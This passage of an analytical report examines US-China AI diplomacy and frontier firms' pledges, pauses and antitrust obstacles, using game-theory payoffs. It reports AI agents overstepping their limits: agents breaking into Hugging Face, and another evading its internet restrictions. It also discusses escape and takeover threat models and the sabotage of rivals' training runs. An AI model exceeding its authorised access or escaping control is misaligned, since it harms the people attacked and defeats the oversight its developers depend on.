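Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". In *Bessent*, Frudd (2026) also quotes him as saying that both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations, but none that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value", and that "whoever wins SI wins". Asked how the United States could cooperate and still win, Bessent said that the two had nothing to do with each other. He was right about the military understanding, since a country can keep humans in command of its weapons while developing AI as fast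 as possible, but this also means that the understanding does not restrain the race.

### What an incident channel would need

VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, asked several specialists how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that both governments would first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents, because a government can share only the incidents it knows about. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026, but a federal channel to Beijing would need a national reporting system.

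The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo suggested a notification whenever an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold would produce more warnings, many of them trivial, but a high one might mean that the first warning came only after people had died.

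The channel would also need technical staff to work out what had happened and decide who should be told. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that both leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems. She distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, but a government affected by an incident may not know which kind it faces. A prompt and honest warning from the other side would be most valuable then, but the government would also find it hardest to believe.

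A government might also prefer to keep quiet. If it reports that an agent has escaped from one of its companies, it accepts blame and may reveal what its systems can do and how its safeguards failed. If it says nothing and its rival traces the attack, the rival may mistake the accident for an act of war. A government therefore has the most reason to report when its rival is likely to find out anyway. Triolo thought the channel could be useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

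Governments that have a direct phone line can still refuse each other's calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Even a channel for reporting incidents that worked perfectly would not limit development. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before test launches of their long-range missiles. The warnings made it less likely that anyone would mistake a test for an attack, but each country could still launch as many missiles as it liked. Similarly, a company could report an incident and resume training a more capable system the same day.

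Preventing misunderstandings could even make racing more attractive. In the earlier payoff table with a common disaster, selfish rivals can sustain mutual restraint only if the expected loss from racing is at least 1. Suppose a channel reduces that loss from 1.2 to 0.9. The value of racing alone then rises from 2.8 to 3.1, which is more than the 3 from mutual restraint, so two sides that had been holding back would start racing. In 2026 the two sides were already racing, so making the race less dangerous would probably be an improvement.

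Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal for the talks was to start a conversation about how each country sees the risks of advanced AI. If both governments were more afraid than they admitted in public, learning this would make each more confident that the other would accept a limit. If one was not afraid, the talks would at least show why there was no agreement.

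### Winning first

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, made an influential case for winning the AI race in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI by developing it quickly, securing its supply chain and denying adversaries chips and equipment. The coalition would use its military superiority to pressure other countries and offer them a share of AI's benefits, until even its main adversaries found it better to join than to compete.

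For Amodei, national advantage was not the only reason to race; concern for everyone could be one too. He argued that an authoritarian government with a decisive lead could use AI to control its own people permanently and dominate others. In January 2025 he also argued that effective chip controls might give the United States and its allies a lasting lead, while a China with millions of advanced chips could match them and put more of its talent and money into military uses.

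Armstrong and colleagues' model gives the idea some support, since a leader with a large, publicly known lead takes more care. But a policy that widens the lead can also increase enmity, and the leader's safety in the model is its lead divided by enmity. If the lead grew from 0.3 to 0.4 while enmity rose from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.4.

The leader must also know how large its lead is and be willing to give up some of it for safety. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, said at a panel in autumn 2026 that the United States was ahead but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up. A government with a lead that small can give up little of it. A rival that expects the coalition to dominate it may also steal the coalition's models or attack its data centres before any incentive to cooperate arrives.

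Amodei's defenders can reply that democracies cannot count on China's restraint, and that a powerful coalition could at least negotiate from strength. The Soviet Union accepted deep arms cuts when it was weaker, but it already had a secure nuclear arsenal, so the cuts did not expose it to conquest.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue that no great power would let another win the AI race. If a rival seemed close to a decisive advantage, a state could steal its secrets, corrupt its training runs with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction and compare it to the nuclear stalemate, in which neither side can strike without being devastated in return.

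The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the threat of sabotage already deters states from seeking AI dominance, because advanced AI projects are vulnerable and rival states have strong reasons to interfere with them. It recommends that governments make this deterrence more stable by clarifying which actions would provoke an attack, building data centres away from cities and improving transparency. It also recommends keeping chips away from terrorists and making more chips domestically.

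In the original payoff table, sabotage could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust game. Suppose a successful attack reduces a lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2. If the attack is more than 50% likely to succeed, racing alone yields less on average than the 3 each side gets from mutual restraint, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium even without goodwill.

However, the saboteur has to know when to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but progress towards superintelligence may consist of better software inside a building that looks the same in satellite images. A state could wait until it has already lost, or act so early that it starts a war over an ordinary commercial model. Governments could also disperse and protect their data centres, or hurry through the most vulnerable stage. Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that more transparency would reduce these mistakes, but deterrence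 would then depend on the same kind of inspection that makes limits hard to negotiate.

Deterrence also does not protect against a system that escapes control by accident before anyone attacks it. Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, wrote in November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine humanity controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field.

### Agreeing on limits

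Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing does not serve a powerful state's interests. They say racing makes nuclear crises more likely and leaves safety researchers too little time to be useful, and that the winner may gain much less than domination. In their view, international cooperation, perhaps with some carefully designed deterrence, offers most of the benefits of racing at a much lower risk.

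A CNN analysis of the September summit, summarised in Greek in Newsbomb's *Γιατί η σύνοδος κορυφής Τραμπ-Σι μπορεί να είναι περισσότερο θέαμα παρά ουσία*, suggested that a major agreement might include limits on AI development or transparency between the two countries' AI industries. It correctly predicted that the summit would produce neither.

A limit on computing power would be easier to check than one on what a model can do. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes that advanced chips periodically record a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later give a record of the training run to inspectors, who could repeat small parts of it to see whether the fingerprints matched. In principle, the developer could show that it had kept to the rules without handing over the whole model. Inspectors would still need to know where the chips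 were, and both governments would have to trust the hardware.

A fixed limit on computing power would also weaken over time, because better methods let developers train the same system with fewer chips. The parties would need to keep lowering the limit or verify more than the number of chips. But it helps that few countries are involved. In a large sample of AI supercomputers that Epoch AI researchers studied in 2025, the United States had about three quarters of the computing power and China about 15%. An agreement between the two could therefore cover most of the danger, unlike a nuclear agreement between Washington and Moscow.

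Defenders of racing reply that China would cheat, that its companies would benefit more from a freeze because they are behind, and that a democratic government could not keep such a large industry waiting. Engineers could help address the first objection by improving verification. The second is harder to answer, and China could make the opposite complaint that a freeze would lock in America's lead. Either government might need compensation, such as access to chips or a share of the benefits, before it accepted a limit.

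### Is it really a race?

Some researchers doubt that the United States and China are pursuing the same goal in AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) argues that there is little evidence of a Chinese state effort to reach superintelligence first, and that American companies and officials have used the idea of a race to oppose regulation and justify building faster. China's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 partly supports this argument, because it set targets for how widely industry and society should use AI by 2027 and 2030, rather than a date for overtaking the United States in general intelligence.

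If he is right, the United States has more room to slow down than its leaders claim, because a country that mainly wants AI in its factories would gain less from American restraint than one racing for domination. But China also set out in 2017 to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and companies such as DeepSeek openly pursue AGI. The Chinese government may say little about its aims because it is uninterested or because it is being discreet.

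The description can also become true because people believe it. If American leaders restrict chips and promise to dominate, Chinese leaders have more reason to develop their own chips and stronger models, whatever they first intended. Bessent told CNBC in November that the United States must stay ahead because dangerous Chinese models would be behind any AI-based attack. But in July, agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Each side sincerely fears the other, enough to sustain a race, though an outsider could reasonably ask what the winner would gain.

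### Less principle, or more danger?

American policy in 2026 fits the claim that powerful states have narrowed their aims. The administration rejected global governance of AI, asked the G20 not to govern it, and justified talks with China by citing the risks to the United States. China continued to describe its aims in universal terms, but they had clear advantages for China.

The link between narrower motives and less cooperation fits these events less well, because contacts between the US and China did not fall when the US government's stated motives narrowed. The Biden administration, which spoke more of shared global problems, held one formal round of AI talks with China and obtained the statement on nuclear weapons. Under the Trump administration, which openly puts America first, the two governments set up a continuing dialogue and agreed to create an emergency channel.

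Shared danger is a plausible reason for the increase, and it is the one Bessent gave, but the timing does not settle whether it was the cause. The US proposed an alert system two months after the attack on Hugging Face. However, Bessent was already talking in May, before the attack, about China's interest in safety rules. The attack may have made the talks more urgent, but it cannot have started them.

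The two leaders also had other reasons to want an AI agreement. They were trying to preserve a trade truce, and a dialogue is an easy result to announce at a summit. China may value being treated as the other great AI power. Trade and status may therefore explain the dialogue better than fear does.

The truce is due to expire in January 2027. If a channel between the two governments survived the truce's collapse, or if either government used it to admit an embarrassing accident, that would be better evidence that they share a fear of AI than anything they signed in 2026.

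## AI firms in the race, 2018 to 2026

Neither the American nor the Chinese government limited how fast its companies developed AI, so the companies set the pace themselves. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, considers why such companies might neglect safety. It compares AI with established industries, where customers, courts and regulators make carelessness expensive. A drug company also has reasons to hurry, but it would pay heavily for selling a dangerous medicine.

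Customers, courts and regulators all put weaker pressure on companies to be safe in AI than in other industries. Customers can't judge how safe a complex model is, and its developer may not know either. Many of the people it could harm have never bought it. Courts can't make a company pay more than it owns, so a disaster whose damages far exceed the company's assets costs it no more than one that just bankrupts it. Regulators struggle to understand the technology, and companies can move abroad to avoid them.

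Competition makes AI firms more likely to neglect safety if coming first brings more advantage than coming second. If they all cut safety work to keep up with each other, they finish in much the same order but with riskier products. Askell and colleagues think this could continue until winning is barely worthwhile. They admit that being first may not bring much advantage, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research.

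They also analyse firms as if profit were their only motive, though they don't believe it is. They treat this as the worst case because other motives, such as not wanting to hurt people, nearly always favour safety. They warn that treating companies as purely profit-seeking can be self-fulfilling.

### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean that firms keep up an acceptable level of safety work while competing in everything else. They list five conditions that make this more likely. One is trust between developers, and the other four correspond to entries in the payoff table.

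In the trust game from the start of the report, racing alone yields 2.5, and A should restrain itself only if it is more than 80% sure that B will too. The next table shows how that threshold falls when one of these illustrative payoffs changes by a point.

| Condition | Change in the payoffs | Trust A then needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Larger shared gains from cooperating** | Mutual restraint rises from 3 to 4 | 57% |
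| **Less to gain by exploiting a cooperative rival** | Racing alone falls from 2.5 to 1.5 | 57% |
| **Less to lose if a rival exploits you** | Restraining alone rises from 0 to 1 | 67% |
| **Larger shared losses if nobody cooperates** | Mutual racing falls from 2 to 1 | 67% |

In 2026, AI systems began to speed up the development of their successors, so a small lead could grow quickly, and a firm that held back alone had more to lose. But several accidents that year made the shared losses from racing much easier to imagine.

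### What the firms promised

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said its primary duty was to humanity. It also promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The promise would typically apply if the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified, so outsiders could not hold it to the promise.

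OpenAI was then a non-profit. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns at 100 times their stake for the first investors. In October 2025 it removed the caps and turned the company into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated mission alongside profit. The non-profit kept about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint the board. OpenAI had said that it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors providing that much wanted ordinary shares.

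Google published its AI principles in 2018 after thousands of employees protested against its work on a military drone project. It promised not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violated international norms. In February 2025 it removed both pledges, though it still promised human oversight and respect for international law. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this kind of moral argument for competing.

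In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, under which it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and it would keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The clause resembles the conditional behaviour that sustains restraint in repeated games, except that OpenAI did not promise to tighten its safeguards if a rival tightened theirs.

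In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that stopping would help nobody while competitors continued.

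These companies mostly pointed to their rivals, or to the cost of keeping up with them, and none said that it cared less about humanity. A firm with unchanged values might have made the same revisions once it saw that it would lose the lead if it alone held back, so the texts are weak evidence of a change in motives. The firms also gave up little by making their early promises. Few people in 2018 expected AGI soon, so OpenAI risked little by offering to step aside for whoever got close to building it.

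### Words and delays in 2026

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Less serious incidents came to light at Anthropic, and in September another OpenAI agent evaded restrictions on its internet access. The table lists what the firms did soon afterwards, possibly in response.

| Act | Cost to the firm | Alone or together | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
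| **OpenAI paused training, August and September** | Weeks of lost training | Alone | Little beyond OpenAI's own account |
| **Heads of four firms endorsed a slower pace, September** | None | Together, in words | Nothing specific |
| **OpenAI shelved a new model, September** | Lost or delayed sales | Alone | Whether the model went on sale |
| **Six firms signed a White House accord, September** | Little | Together | Whatever each firm's auditor published |
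| **Anthropic gave outside evaluators access, October** | Staff time and some risk to secrets | Alone, though OpenAI promised the same | Published findings, with redactions |
| **Anthropic delayed training and releases, autumn** | At least six weeks | Alone | Releases, and probably training through the evaluators |

The costly acts were all unilateral and the joint acts were all cheap. We would expect this from rivals in a coordination trap.

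The most influential statement was *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Anthropic's head published on 12 September (Amodei, 2026). Amodei argued that companies must improve AI more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that in six to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet.

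Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, but he wrote that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that frontier firms admit independent evaluators, that firms in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to admitting evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) makes the fair objection that letting outsiders observe development is not the same as slowing it.

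The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within a span of nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators as well, according to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" but later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed a model over safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

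Separately, more than 1,300 computer scientists had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter by late September, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The letter urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow down safely, a request that is easier to support than a slowdown itself.

### What the pauses amounted to

OpenAI had slowed its training before the essay appeared. According to its own *Path to Astra* (2026), in August it took a two-week pause from the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Six days after that run began, it started releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time. The pause therefore delayed OpenAI somewhat but did not keep its next product off the market for long.

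In late September OpenAI went further and paused training of its latest models, saying it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, Associated Press reported. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The training pause is better evidence of restraint than the shelving, since any careful company might hold back a product that exceeds its instructions, knowing that customers would complain and some might sue. However, outsiders could verify little about the pause.

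Anthropic still released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, according to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). But on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and would extend the delay if its safeguards were not ready. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. The company had also paused general releases of new frontier models, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

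Anthropic also transferred dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and was transferring more than 100 others, while small-scale research continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). These transfers are harder to dismiss as publicity than an essay, because engineers who strengthen security are not building the next product.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", since American frontier firms are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Anthropic's February policy did not require the delay. The company had decided nine months earlier that it should not pause alone without a significant lead, but it slowed down alone while its rivals were close behind.

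There is little sign that they slowed down in return. Hassabis endorsed pacing in September, but Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a report published by the partisan website Freedom Bunker. Google could have slowed its research while still selling what it had already built, but nothing it announced suggests it did.

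A firm that keeps developing AI but stops releasing it, as Musk suggested companies might, reduces misuse by the public but hides its progress from rivals. In models where rivals watch each other, learning of progress later makes restraint harder to sustain. Anthropic's pause in releases is less worrying in this respect because the company also delayed training and admitted outsiders.

### Two weeks alone, two months together

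Anthropic also began a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time it will not use the model for research that makes later models more capable, though safety research may go ahead. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Suppose a firm would otherwise produce a new frontier model every three months, and the wait delays the next one by its full length. A 14-day wait makes the cycle about 15% longer, a 60-day wait makes it about two thirds longer, and a 90-day wait roughly doubles it. The real effect would be smaller because staff can keep working with older models during the wait.

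Anthropic will wait 14 days by itself, but it wants a wait four to six times as long if everyone has to observe it. The difference is a rough measure of how much its restraint depends on its rivals. Some of the difference may only reflect caution about an untried rule, since the company describes the 14 days as a trial and may lengthen them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, wants its benefits for medicine and science, and believes that companies can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi complains that Amodei does not explain how he would discover that he was wrong, or whether he would favour a pause that included everyone.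 An answer to the second question would show whether he objects to any pause or only to a unilateral one.

### Letting evaluators in

Outside evaluators can tell rivals and the public whether a firm is keeping its commitments. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a testing organisation, had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remained off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing what they cover.

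Getting this far took some argument because Anthropic and OpenAI, fearing leaks of trade secrets, had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Information that matters to anyone judging the risk can also matter to a rival, a commercial version of the problem Coe and Vaynman find in arms inspections. The companies also choose their own evaluators, and thezvi thinks they have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised.

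METR has shown that it will publish unwelcome findings. In its May review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report's conclusion was not adequately supported, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly framed survey of staff. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A rival would want this kind of information before agreeing to limit the pace of AI development.

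But evaluators can only check promises that a firm has made, and by December no frontier firm had promised its rivals that it would develop AI at a particular pace. METR could confirm that Anthropic had not started its next training run, but it could not stop the run or see whether Google had started one.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads or representatives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which spread a weaker version of outside checking. Each firm agreed to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check its controls, hire an independent auditor and appoint a board committee to oversee this work. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories did not name a common auditor or testing method, but agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

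The firms that signed the accord accepted no limit on pace, deadlines or penalties. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical blog post, points out that they had spent the month asking for stricter rules than the ones they signed, and that every frontier laboratory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord is very weak evidence that firms will slow down together, though it did bring in Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had not joined the September endorsements, and its common list of controls may be useful later.

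### Why some firms slowed down

Principle is one possible reason, and employees are an important source of it. Two researchers left Anthropic shortly before Amodei's first essay. Jacob Coxon warned that companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and Joe Benton said they were underinvesting in safety. Frontier firms compete fiercely for such people. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies become much more interested in that practice.

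If he is right, employees' principles can change how even unprincipled firms behave, because a company that ignores those principles loses talent. Amodei calls this a race to the top. He admits that it works better for a company in the lead and that leading also speeds up the field. thezvi replies that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence, and that the better practices are still inadequate.

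Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers saw the September essay as marketing for Anthropic's stock market listing, which followed in November. A reputation for caution may well attract customers and investors, but a company trying only to impress investors would not usually hold back its next product in the month it went public. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the second essay, which shows at least that the delay did not frighten investors.

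Liability explains OpenAI's pause in training better than it explains Anthropic's later delay. A firm whose agents break into another company can face lawsuits and investigations, even if it has not released the model. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other firms. The legal risk gave OpenAI a strong selfish reason to stop training until it could contain its agents. Anthropic's delay did not follow a new incident, though the company could still have been trying to avoid one.

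The prospect of regulation may also have mattered. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, and a company that expects rules has reasons to shape them and to show good behaviour before they arrive. But the threat of federal limits was hardly growing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Trump dismissed the idea that AI would destroy humanity as a "HOAX" and signed a voluntary accord two weeks later. Anthropic's most expensive act of restraint came after the accord, when a firm that feared only federal regulation could have relaxed.

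Fear of a common disaster fits the timing better. The arguments about losing control of AI were years old, but the big pauses came only after the firms had seen their own systems misbehave. Fear is also consistent with most of the delays being short, since frightened but self-interested firms would still worry about slowing down alone. It does not easily explain why Anthropic moved further than Google, which faced the same danger. Different beliefs about the risk, different principles or Anthropic's own incidents could account for that, but the public record does not show which did.

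The order of events fits poorly with the claim that weaker principles make restraint harder. Anthropic weakened its written pledge in February but accepted a real delay in the autumn. OpenAI made it easier to relax its safeguards in 2025, then paused training in 2026. Danger seems to have affected the firms' conduct more than the wording of their policies did. Stronger principles might still have produced longer or earlier delays.

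### The law on slowing down together

The July incidents did not lead to a joint delay, and one obstacle is antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American companies to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts condemn some agreements, including price fixing and bare limits on output, without examining their effects. Courts judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. If a court put a joint slowdown in the first group, a safety argument would probably not save it.

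In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in an antitrust case. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that engineers who competed on price would do dangerous work. The Court held that exempting potentially dangerous goods and services from the Sherman Act would amount to repealing it.

Competition authorities have good reasons to be suspicious of cooperation between rival firms. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million after finding that they and Daimler had used meetings about diesel exhaust cleaning, a technology that protects people, to agree not to compete in cleaning beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the scheme. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, reports that American specialists feared a collective AI slowdown could also be an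 illegal agreement.

In September, four subscribers to AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging an agreement to slow development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they based their complaint on the companies' public statements. They say the coordination began in July, when leading laboratories signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. The subscribers agree that AI should slow down for safety, but they object to private companies arranging it among themselves and say the arrangement would make paid subscriptions less valuable.

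A firm may therefore lawfully pause by itself for as long as it likes, and a rival may follow its example if it decides to do so independently. But if a firm offers to slow down on the condition that a rival does the same, and the rival accepts, the exchange looks very much like a contract and is legally risky. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range of danger, this conditional restraint works while pausing alone fails.

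Companies have some safer options, such as funding joint safety research while each sets its own timetable. An American law gives registered research ventures partial antitrust protection. Companies can also admit evaluators without consulting one another, as banks admit supervisors. For more ambitious cooperation, Amodei suggested government mediation or an antitrust waiver. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and think safety talks can proceed without one.

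Legislation would remove most of the need for firms to reach agreements with each other, since they would all follow a common rule. Amodei moved in this direction in his second essay, asking for mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, waiting periods, and a power for officials to stop a model whose safeguards do not match its capabilities.

### Does pacing protect the leaders?

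Any of these rules might also protect the firms that are already ahead. A large company can afford lawyers, auditors and a special board committee more easily than a new one. According to AI Central, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has described the laboratories' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors through compliance costs. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, says Amodei gives much more thought to controlling AI than to controlling the officials who could shut it down.

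Chinese state media made the same complaint about countries, with China Daily calling the proposal a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The complaint has some merit, because Amodei wants international coordination with China while the United States keeps its chip export controls. A slowdown combined with those controls could both reduce danger and preserve America's lead.

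The objection is strongest against paperwork and weakest against limits on the pace of AI development. A hypothetical $10 million audit would be trivial for a firm with revenue of $50 billion but could bankrupt a start-up. A 90-day wait before a firm can use a new frontier model to help build its successor mainly hurts the firm that has just built one. Competitors behind it can use the time to catch up, unless the rule also covers them. Amodei would apply his rules to firms at or near the frontier, so the wait could also bind the closest challengers, but not small companies.

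Amodei's positions on liability and state law also count against explaining his proposals as simple self-protection. An industry that writes its own rules usually asks Congress to override stricter state laws and shield compliant companies from lawsuits. Amodei wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he wants careless companies to remain liable even if they have obeyed every regulation. Critics can answer that liability, like regulation, is easier for a rich company to bear.

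A rule that protects an incumbent can still be worth having. The limits on CFCs suited DuPont and also helped the ozone layer. A rule should be judged by whether it reduces danger enough to justify the competition it removes, which depends partly on who writes it. The signatories of the White House accord agreed that it may make sense to turn their controls into law, and in the meantime they will meet to set the standards themselves.
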